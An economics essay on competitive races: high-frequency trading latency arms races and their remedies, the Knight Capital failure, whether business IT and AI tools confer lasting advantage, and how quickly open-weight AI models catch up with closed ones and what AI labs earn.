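Each firm does better by buying the connection, whatever the other does. Once both have it, neither is faster than the other and each is $2 million a year poorer. They will face the same choice when a faster connection becomes available. The two makers of machine parts at least produced cheaper parts for their customers. The public benefits from the trading firms' $4 million a year only because wrong prices are corrected slightly sooner.

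Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this contest using prices for S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. But the profit from each opportunity stayed constant, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Budish and his co-authors estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

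The profit depends on how far the price jumps before anyone can respond, so faster competitors didn't shrink it. Copying can use up the mispricing behind a published strategy, but every new jump in Chicago creates another stale price to snipe. The spread of technology had closed the gap between rivals without reducing the prize, which is the most dangerous combination in Armstrong's race model.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

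Most market records leave out orders that arrived too late, so researchers can see who won a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. These messages, about 2.2 billion of them, covered 350 large British companies and included the exchange's replies to traders whose orders had failed.

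"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer at nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day per company, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

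The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races would have lost the winner money if its trade had been valued a second later. But races made up 22% of the trading volume in those 100 companies. This share depends on how close together two messages must be to count as competing, and it rose to 44% under the loosest definition.

Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so even the leading firms lost often, as we would expect of close rivals. In races, these firms did about 80% of the trading against other people's quotes but had posted only 42% of the quotes that traders accepted.

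Other investors pay for this, but only a little on each trade. For every £1 million traded outside the races, the winners made about £53, while the average cost of trading was a little over £300. Aquilina and colleagues therefore calculate that trading would cost about 17% less without latency arbitrage. They estimate that races were worth £60 million a year in Britain and roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of trading in London, and under other assumptions their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

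### The same upgrade for everyone

Swedish stock trading offers a more direct test of what happens when every competitor can buy the same tool. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues followed 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They measured a firm's speed by how soon it could place a new order after another trader accepted one of its standing offers.

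A firm's revenue depended on its speed rank, not its absolute speed. The five fastest firms earned substantially more than the rest, and the fastest did especially well. These firms reached more of the opportunities first, but they earned no more per krona traded than slower firms, so they don't seem to have understood the market any better.

Fast firms might also have been better run in other ways, so Baron and his co-authors looked at two upgrades, in 2011 and 2012, to the Stockholm exchange's *colocation* service, which lets traders keep their computers beside the exchange's own. Not every firm bought the upgrades at once, and those that did may not have been equally good at using them. Firms that moved up the speed ranking then earned more than firms that moved down. The upgrades changed which firms were ahead even though the exchange had offered them to every firm.

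The leading firms also kept their advantage despite competition. Revenue stayed as concentrated as before over the five years, even though new firms joined and the fastest firms became much faster. The new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. These figures are for revenue because the Swedish data don't include equipment costs. Accounts from five large trading firms showed no sign that higher revenue came with higher costs, but five firms are too few to rule it out.

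In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray reports that firms known for specialised high-speed chips are now also competing to have the most computing power for machine learning. More computing power can produce better predictions as well as faster ones, so rewards in this contest may depend less on rank alone than they do in sniping.

### Skipping checks to save time

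Before an order reaches an exchange, a computer can check whether it is absurdly large or would take the firm past its loss limit, but each check takes time. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes interviews with more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did this to reduce delay.

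This is unusually direct evidence that competing on speed leads firms to take less care. A few firms also said they changed old code and put it into live trading within minutes. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had every exchange. At one firm, a programmer fixing the error behind one incident introduced the bug that caused another. However, the interviewers found no clear pattern in what caused these failures, so we can't say how many came from haste.

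Some firms relied on brokers or exchanges to catch their mistakes, but the exchanges' checks did not stop every bad order. Brokers were also under pressure to be fast, because some advertised how quickly they could check a customer's order. An exchange can avoid this problem by running the checks itself, because the checks then delay all its traders equally and nobody moves up the ranking by skipping them. Gan's common rule for AI labs works the same way.

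### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure in high-speed trading happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, traced the failure to an old piece of software.

Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept a running count so that it would stop once the smaller orders had filled the original. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

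In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that handled small investors' orders. The code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. It had no working count of what it had filled, so it kept sending orders after the originals were complete. Knight's computers turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. In trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven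 working servers, which made those malfunction too.

Competition may be partly to blame. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) notes that the NYSE had designed its programme partly to take business away from firms like Knight, so Knight had a stake in being ready on the first day. Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, adds that the regulator had approved the programme only a month before it began. The NYSE had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year, and its rival Nasdaq had changed its own 93 times. One adviser to trading firms wanted a slower pace so that people had time to test their systems.

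But the SEC's findings concern poor controls, not haste. It concluded that a simple written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. The NYSE had published the details the previous October, and Knight had successfully tested the programme earlier in the year. Its rivals faced the same deadline and don't appear to have had similar trouble. Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, and checking an eighth server would hardly have delayed it. The faults in the old code were already seven to nine years old.

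Poor practice therefore explains the accident much better than a rush to meet the deadline. Competition could still have encouraged Knight to spend too little on controls over the years, but the SEC's order doesn't cover why the controls were weak. Speed made the mistake more expensive, because a clerk repeating the same wrong order by telephone could not have made 4 million trades in one morning.

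Knight's losses also suggest that firms don't always take care, even when they stand to suffer the harm themselves. The accident nearly bankrupted the company, which merged with a competitor the following year. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after leaving test data in a live system, but it fixed only that fault. Unlike Armstrong's teams, which know how much risk they are accepting in order to win, Knight doesn't seem to have known how much risk it was taking. The SEC fined it $12 million, in the first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

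### Removing the reward for arriving first

Budish and colleagues argue that the speed race is a flaw in how exchanges work, and that exchanges could fix it by running *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, ignoring the order in which they arrived.

If the market maker's cancellation of the stale $500.01 offer arrives before the batch closes, the offer disappears, even if four buyers were faster. If the cancellation misses the deadline, the buyers have to compete on price. A firm that bids $500.02 loses to one that bids $500.04, so the price rises towards $500.05 and the market maker keeps most of the $40.

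Speed would still matter just before each deadline. Being 10 microseconds faster than a rival helps a firm only if news arrives so close to the deadline that the firm's order makes the batch and the rival's misses it. With a batch every 100,000 microseconds, that happens for about one price jump in 10,000. In continuous trading, the same 10 microseconds could decide every race between them. A 10-microsecond safety check would therefore put a firm at almost no disadvantage under batching. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that batching would probably make markets less vulnerable to small, sudden crashes.

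A *speed bump* is a deliberate delay, typically much shorter than a second. It has to treat messages differently to help, because an equal delay for every message would still let the first to arrive leave first. Suppose an exchange waits 350 microseconds before processing any order that would trade against an existing offer, but processes cancellations immediately. A market maker that is 10 microseconds slower than the fastest sniper can then cancel its offer with 340 microseconds to spare. Snipers gain nothing by being slightly faster than one another, although a market maker still has to respond within the delay.

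The American exchange IEX uses a variation on this. It delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but its own computers can adjust the prices of certain resting orders without waiting. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. In 2020 it rejected a plan by Cboe, another exchange operator, for one of its exchanges to delay only orders that would trade against existing quotes. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading.

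Regulators and exchanges disagree about the remedies, and this record doesn't show how well the remedies work. Aquilina and colleagues based their predicted 17% saving on a continuous market, and traders might behave differently if the rules changed. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that trading firms and other businesses that profit from the race have good reason to oppose reform. Exchanges, for example, sell fast data and space beside their computers, and both would be worth less if speed no longer decided who wins.

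Some exchanges have instead restricted particular ways of getting ahead. On the network of Eurex, Europe's biggest derivatives exchange, the first few bytes of a message reserve its place in the queue. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into trading system dynamics*, this encouraged traders to start sending messages just to hold a place, which put a heavy load on the system. In 2020 Eurex gave them an address to which they could redirect false starts, so that its network would discard them early. This protected the exchange's computers, but traders still gained by arriving first.

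Five years later, the French trading firm Mosaic Finance accused competitors of sending Eurex millions of malformed messages. When news arrived, a competitor could supposedly use the part of a message it had already sent as the beginning of an order. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that in Mosaic's laboratory tests the trick gained up to 6.4 billionths of a second, about the time light takes to travel two metres. That was enough to make a firm four times as likely to arrive first. Mosaic has an interest in the dispute, and Eurex denied that the practice existed in the form Mosaic described. A German court dismissed Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without deciding who was right.

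Eurex then decided that from 20 April 2026 it would replace its message limit with one that, according to Global Trading, also covers malformed messages. Eurex said the change was an improvement in monitoring, not a ban. The NYSE, Cboe and the Hong Kong exchange also acted against the technique in early 2026, but the SEC suspended Cboe's rule in March after a traders' group objected, Global Trading reported.

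## Business computing and AI tools at work

Most companies, such as insurers and retail chains, buy software to do their ordinary work more cheaply, not to beat rivals by billionths of a second. Their rivals can usually buy the same software. Businesses have used computers this way for more than half a century, so economists have had plenty of time to study who kept the gains.

### Why Carr thought computers had stopped mattering

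American companies put less than 5% of their capital spending into information technology (IT) in 1965 and nearly 50% by the end of the 1990s. In *IT Doesn't Matter*, Carr (2003) argued that many executives were wrong to assume that anything so important must also help them beat their rivals. He reasoned that a company gains an edge only from something its rivals can't have or do, and by 2003 almost any company could afford to store, process and send data.

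Carr compared computers with railways and electricity, which are worth far more when many companies share them. Early users of such technologies can still gain an advantage for a while. Around 1900, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts benefited from having its factory near Niagara Falls, close to one of the first big hydroelectric plants. Other manufacturers gained by using the new power better. Factories had traditionally run all their machines from one waterwheel through pulleys and gears, and many owners just replaced the wheel with a generator. A few put an electric motor in each machine and got rid of the pulleys.

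Both advantages disappeared as electricity spread. The number of central power stations rose from 468 in 1889 to 4,364 in 1917, and builders began putting power outlets throughout every new factory. Carr expected software to become ordinary even faster. Computing power that cost $480 in 1978 cost $4 in 1995. A company that buys a ready-made program also buys the way of working built into it, so a rival can copy both by buying the same program.

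Carr advised companies to spend less on IT, let impatient rivals pay for the experiments, and worry more about breakdowns and security breaches than about clever new uses. A company that waits instead of racing gives up a short lead but gets cheaper equipment that others have already tested.

### More output but no more profit

Some evidence for Carr's view was already nearly ten years old. In *The Three Faces of IT Value*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) compared what 367 large firms spent on computers between 1988 and 1992 with what they produced and earned. An extra dollar's worth of computers was associated with about 87 cents of extra output a year, while a dollar of other equipment and buildings was associated with about 9 cents. Computers go out of date quickly, but they would have paid for themselves even if owning them had cost 34% of their value every year.

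Yet firms with more computers did not earn a higher return on their assets or on their shareholders' money. The same thing happened to the two makers of machine parts once both had the tool. Hitt and Brynjolfsson give the real example of banking, where cash machines and other technology created a lot of value but also made it easier for new competitors to enter and cut prices.

The test for profits was weak, though. If computers raised output as much as the study estimated, they should have raised the return on assets by about 0.7%. The standard error of the profit estimate was larger than that, so Hitt and Brynjolfsson could easily have missed a real gain, as they acknowledge. They reached the same result with 370 firms in *Productivity without Profit?* (1996).

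They also estimated that falling computer prices were worth $4.1 billion to customers in 1990. They based this on how much more computing the firms bought as it became cheaper, assuming that competition passes the benefit on to customers. The estimate is good evidence that computers were worth much more than they cost, but they did not observe customers receiving the money.

### The same argument about AI

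David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney apply similar reasoning to AI in MIT Sloan Management Review. They say that a lasting advantage has to be valuable, unique to one company and hard to imitate, and that AI meets only the first condition. Small models with 7 billion parameters now do as well as models ten times that size used to. Researchers publish their methods, and universities are training many more specialists. Companies may also need less and less of their own data to adapt a general model to a new job.

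One of their examples is a group of start-ups building cheap digital therapists on the same few AI models. One start-up might stand out at first because it wrote a better prompt or tested more thoroughly for harmful behaviour. But its rivals would soon catch up, and the company with the best relationships for finding patients would win in the long run. Barney gives a simpler example in the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage*. If every toothbrush maker asks a chatbot for seven new ideas, they all get roughly the same seven.

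The argument is convincing about access to AI but less convincing about results, because companies with the same model can have very different complementary assets. Wingate and his co-authors accept that companies will still differ in creativity and relationships, and expect those differences to matter more once everyone has AI. If so, companies that are already stronger in these areas could pull further ahead.

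### The gaps that opened after the 1990s

Something like this seems to have happened with business software. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, in an article CIO reprinted as *IT investments that matter*, examined all publicly traded American companies from the 1960s to 2005. From the mid-1990s, the gap between the best and worst performers in an industry grew, and a few companies took a larger share of sales. The leaders also overtook one another more often. All three changes were greatest in the industries that relied most on IT.

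McAfee and Brynjolfsson write that "winners can win big and fast, but not necessarily for very long," and explain this with a chain of pharmacies. Before company-wide software, a manager who found a better way to fill prescriptions might win customers in one town, but the idea spread slowly to other branches through memos and training sessions. With the software, the chain can introduce it in every branch almost at once. A rival can then respond with a different improvement and take the customers back.

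Shared technology may make a lead shorter but more valuable while it lasts. A two-year lead is worth much more to a company that can use it in 4,000 branches than to one that can use it in a single town. Rivals would then have good reason to keep competing even if none expected to stay ahead.

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, studied the software that companies develop for their own use, on which they spend about $250 billion a year. He estimates that this software accounts for most of the growth in industry concentration and that it benefits the top four firms in each industry far more than the rest. An earlier version, *Information Technology & Industry Concentration* (2017), also links IT systems to wider profit margins at those top firms. The largest companies seem to have kept an advantage by building software their rivals couldn't buy, whereas Carr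 had expected cheap ready-made programs to make most private software a waste of money.

Bessen disagrees with McAfee and Brynjolfsson about how secure the leaders are. According to Enterprise, a business news service, he found that a top-four firm's chance of falling out of the top four within four years had dropped from over 20% to around 10%. They may disagree partly because of what they measured, since firms can change places within the top four without leaving it. But if Bessen is right, leads now last longer as well as being more valuable.

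Software is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that big American companies had been increasing their share of business for a century, since long before computers. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and IT, and industries where concentration rose more also grew faster.

The OECD's *The best versus the rest* compares the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all other firms, across 24 mostly rich countries.

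| Yearly growth in output per worker, 2001–13 | Top 5% of firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% |

At these rates, the ratio of the top firms' output per worker to everyone else's grew by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services over the 12 years. The OECD reselected the top 5% each year, so these weren't always the same firms, although most newcomers had already been near the top.

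The OECD suggests that digital technology lets the best firms win larger markets, and that copying them has become harder because new technologies require more know-how and more investment alongside the technology itself. New technologies now reach other countries faster, but take longer to reach all the firms within a country. Government policy matters too, as the gap between the best firms and the rest widened most in industries that governments had done least to open to competition.

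### What the software doesn't include

Computerworld reported Brynjolfsson's figures for the average costs of a large software project. Companies spent $3.2 million on software and $0.8 million on hardware. They spent another $9.3 million on trying out the system, redesigning their work and paying consultants, and $7.5 million on training and other costs of introducing it. A rival that buys the same software has therefore paid only about 15% of what the first company spent on the whole project.

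The changes a company makes alongside new software may decide whether the software is useful. Suppose two distributors, A and B, buy the same stock-control software. A also rearranges its warehouses and lets its staff reorder goods without asking head office, while B carries on as before. The table gives the yearly savings for a distributor in each situation.

| | Old way of working | New way of working |
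|---|---|---|
| Without the software | $0 | $1 million |
| With the software | $0.5 million | $6 million |

The software saves B $0.5 million a year. It saves A $5 million a year on top of the $1 million A would have saved by reorganising without it. Both firms paid the same price, but the software is worth ten times as much to A because A's new way of working is a complementary asset. If B needs three years to reorganise, A's lead will last about three years, even though B had the software from the start.

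Real companies differ in much the same way. In an interview with CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Brynjolfsson described ten years of data on 800 large firms. Those that used more IT did better on average, but hundreds spent heavily with disappointing results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Some Companies Benefit More from IT Investments than Others* describes similar research on 1,167 firms, in which performance depended on IT together with how a company organised its work. Hitt and Brynjolfsson's early result on profits was an average, so it may hide large gains and losses at individual firms.

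Carr's history of electricity suggests that complementary assets can spread too. At first, few factory owners thought to put a motor in each machine, but later every new factory was wired for it. If consultants sell A's method to everyone, or the software company builds it into the next version, B may catch up in months. Loyal customers or twenty years of good records would be much harder to buy.

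### An AI writer for freelancers

Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply for short jobs, provides the best evidence on what happens when people competing for the same work get an AI tool. In April 2023 the site introduced a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Only workers on its more expensive membership plans had the button, though others could pay for OpenAI's GPT-4. Employers couldn't see who had used the button.

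Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed about 5 million cover letters from eight months around the launch and measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job description. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters matched well, presumably because writing such a letter took effort and showed that the applicant had understood the job.

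The tool made letters match much better, and people who had previously written poorly matched letters gained the most. But once anyone might have used the tool, employers could learn less about an applicant from a good letter. The correlation between how well a letter matched and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who still wrote good letters by hand benefited less from them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) had found a similar decline on the same site, using a language model to judge the letters.

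Employers then paid more attention to workers' records on the site. The correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. This probably helped established workers and made it harder for newcomers to get started, since newcomers could now write equally good letters but had no past jobs to point to.

Workers who got access to the tool may have been about 5% more likely to hear back from an employer, although this result was not robust. There was no sign of more hiring overall, and pay didn't change. Any jobs that users gained must therefore have come largely at other applicants' expense, just as a basketball team that hires another analyst can win more games only if other teams lose more.

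Even with the tool, some applicants did better than others. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, while those who had written better letters before the launch spent longer revising it. Workers were more likely to get a job offer from the applications they spent longer editing. The difference was large compared with the average chance of an offer, which was under half a percent per application. But workers may have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them, so the editing may not have caused the offers.

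Giving employers an AI writer had a similar result. *新江湖演义* (观潮Guanchao, 2026), a Chinese commentary on competition between AI agents, describes an experiment in which employers given AI drafts of their job descriptions were 19% more likely to post a job but made no more successful matches. According to the commentary, applicants spent about six times as much time on the additional posts as employers saved by using the drafts.

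### Who gets more out of AI

The freelancers' tool narrowed the gap in one skill, but other AI tools won't necessarily do the same. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a review of research up to February 2026, Imas contrasts a customer-support worker whose productivity rises by 35% with a senior software developer who barely notices a difference from the same tool. The benefit depends on what the person was already good at and what the job requires.

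Having an equally good model can matter more than knowing how to use it. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In some of the markets, it secretly gave some people a weaker model. 观潮Guanchao reports that, on average, the stronger model's users completed about two more deals and sold the same item for $3.64 more. The stronger model sold one bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it for $38. Telling the model to bargain hard made almost no difference, and people with the weaker model hardly noticed the disadvantage. This was a small experiment within one company, but in a case like this, giving everyone the same model would remove most of the advantage.

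Companies still differ widely in how they use AI. OECD (2026) found that 20.2% of firms in member countries with data used it in 2025. Stanford HAI's report gives a much higher figure, 88% of organizations, so the results must depend heavily on which organizations a survey covers and what it counts as use. In a separate OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms, described in Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*, 61% used at least one AI application. But 76% of those users relied on basic tools for isolated tasks, and fewer than 4% had built AI into much of their work.

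The gap between the heaviest users and the rest is also growing. Capelouto (2026), in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, reported OpenAI's data on its business customers. In January 2026, the top tenth of companies generated 2.6 times as much text per user as a typical company, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much. All these companies had the same supplier, so access alone did not make them similar. However, OpenAI makes money from heavy use, and generating a lot of text doesn't prove that a company benefits from it.

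AI's effect on a company's productivity is harder to establish. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, found that firms using AI tended to be more productive than firms that didn't, partly because they had more skilled staff and had gone digital earlier. Productive firms may simply be quicker to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, suggests that the gaps between firms could widen if large firms with a lot of know-how adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better. It leaves the effect on output to future research.

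Hedge fund returns are more direct evidence. Generative AI widened the gaps between funds, but early adopters of older kinds of AI eventually lost their lead. The current gap between companies could also be temporary if the laggards learn what the leaders are doing.

### When it pays a user to hurry

A shared tool tends to narrow the gaps between people when it does for everyone what only some could do before. Such a tool helped the weakest letter writers in this way, and chess computers did the same for players without strong training partners. A shared tool tends to widen the gaps when it adds to something people already have, such as specialist staff or good records. Both effects can occur in the same market, as they probably did for the newcomers on Freelancer.com.

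How much a company loses by adopting a tool late depends on how quickly it can get everything else it needs to use the tool well. If it can buy a finished system that already includes a good way of working, Carr's advice to wait is sensible. If its staff can learn only by spending two years changing how they work, a rival that starts today will be two years ahead, and buying a better model later won't make up the time.

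A company in that position has good reason to start reorganising early, but much less reason to get each new model a week before its competitors. It can also use that time to check that the model is safe for its customers without losing much. Businesses like high-speed trading are an exception, because a firm that is slightly ahead takes all the gains. Companies that build AI models have different reasons to hurry, because their profits depend on selling the tool that everyone else is learning to use.

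## How long a lead in AI models lasts and what it earns

A developer can charge the most for an AI model while nobody else offers one as good. In principle, that period ends at the latest when an equally good open-weight model appears, because other companies can then run the free model and sell access for little more than the cost of computing. Researchers can measure how long an open-weight model takes to catch up by giving both models the same tests.

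### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer, reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

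The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If a model launches two months behind and remains the best open model for three months, it is five months behind by the end and three and a half months behind on average, so an average over time will be longer than the lags at launch. Raschka gives launch lags ranging from 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to 175 days, for Amazon's Ergo.

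Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. For hacking and other cybersecurity skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested these skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

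| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Major open models since 2024, at launch | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Comparison of 17 tests | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
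| Comparison of 17 tests | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between published and secret tests is probably the most important one in the table. A developer can train a model on problems that closely resemble a published test, which raises the score without improving the model as much on other tasks. The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese labs concentrate slightly more on test scores than American labs do, because investors and users want to see them keeping up. But secret tests may exaggerate how far open models lag, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

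How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

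Researchers disagree about the trend as well. In the comparison of 17 tests, the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of a new kind, and found that each generation caught up in half the time. Catching up took 8.5 months for models that reason step by step, and 4.8 to 6 months for models that work as agents. Both trends can be real, because the leaders may have released several better models before anyone matches their first one.

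Closed labs catch up with one another much sooner. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 moved slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Gemini came out in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than both in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it 14 days later. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two companies were roughly level throughout. Labs may also have had their models for months before releasing them, and none of these lags includes that time.

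Short leads have not slowed model releases. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of AI agents, compared with every 213 days in the early years of language models.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn from published research. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering. Cloutier and colleagues point out that others could already see OpenAI heading this way from a research paper on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning and from its hiring of Noam Brown. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on letting models reason for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

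A lab can slow rivals who take this route by publishing less, and Mladenovic and his co-authors predict from theory that leaders will do so. But selling a new kind of model still reveals that such a model is possible, and rivals can then work out much of the method by experimenting.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2023 researchers left Meta for Mistral, a French start-up that released one of the year's strongest open models that December. A lab can pay people to stay or give fewer of them access to its most valuable methods. But it has little control over what people remember when they leave, and withholding methods from its own researchers would slow its work too.

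Leaders have the least control over the falling cost of computing. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148, against 150 for GPT-5. The computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither model's figure includes failed experiments, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a follower can match a leader's last model with much less computing. Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models within a year.

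A follower can save more effort through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. The follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, so it benefits from the work the leader did to find out what a good answer looks like.

Leaders can make distillation harder by closing accounts that send suspiciously many questions, or by hiding the reasoning a model produces before its answer. They can't prevent it completely while selling the model, because someone copying it sees the same answers as any other customer. Interconnects argues that distillation helps Chinese labs keep up but that restricting it would not decide who stays close to the frontier. Cloutier and his co-authors consider distillation more important, though neither article estimates how many months it saves.

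Customer feedback may be harder for competitors to copy. When people use a coding agent at work, its developer can learn which attempts succeed and use those results to train the next model. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate. A competitor can train its own model on the agent's answers, a method called distillation, but it can't see whether those answers solved the customer's problem.

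### What happens to the price

Once several companies can offer the same ability, its price falls quickly. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold over 45 months, or about threefold a year. The early fall was faster, with the cost of this level of ability dropping by around 90% in its first 16 months, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*

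Other estimates are larger still. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices typically fall by a factor of 50 each year. These studies hold different abilities fixed and cover different periods, so they don't support a single rate of decline for every model. Prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices, according to Mozilla, which calls this the first such rise for an open model.

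Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. The newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the published version of Demirer's study, in which the typical model in use improved from 0.30 to 0.44 on an intelligence scale during 2025. A lab that kept selling the same model would therefore face falling prices and lose customers at the same time, which gives it a reason to release another model soon.

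### Who earns the money

Anthropic's accounts are unusually detailed because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) report the figures from its filing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of OpenAI's figures.

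| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI's revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating result | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

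An operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including the shares it gives to staff. OpenAI may adjust its figures differently, but no plausible difference in accounting would close the gap between a company that roughly covers its costs and one that spends more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

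Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales within a single quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.7 billion and OpenAI about $5.7 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose from about 45% to 63%, and it stayed there in the third. Dina notes that Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead but can hardly explain such a large change in three months.

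Race models depend on how much business a lab gains by getting ahead, and third-quarter revenue gives a rough idea. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality. Users disliked several of them, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Over the same months, OpenAI's growth recovered from 18% to almost 50%, which press reports attribute to new models, steep price cuts and a push into agents.

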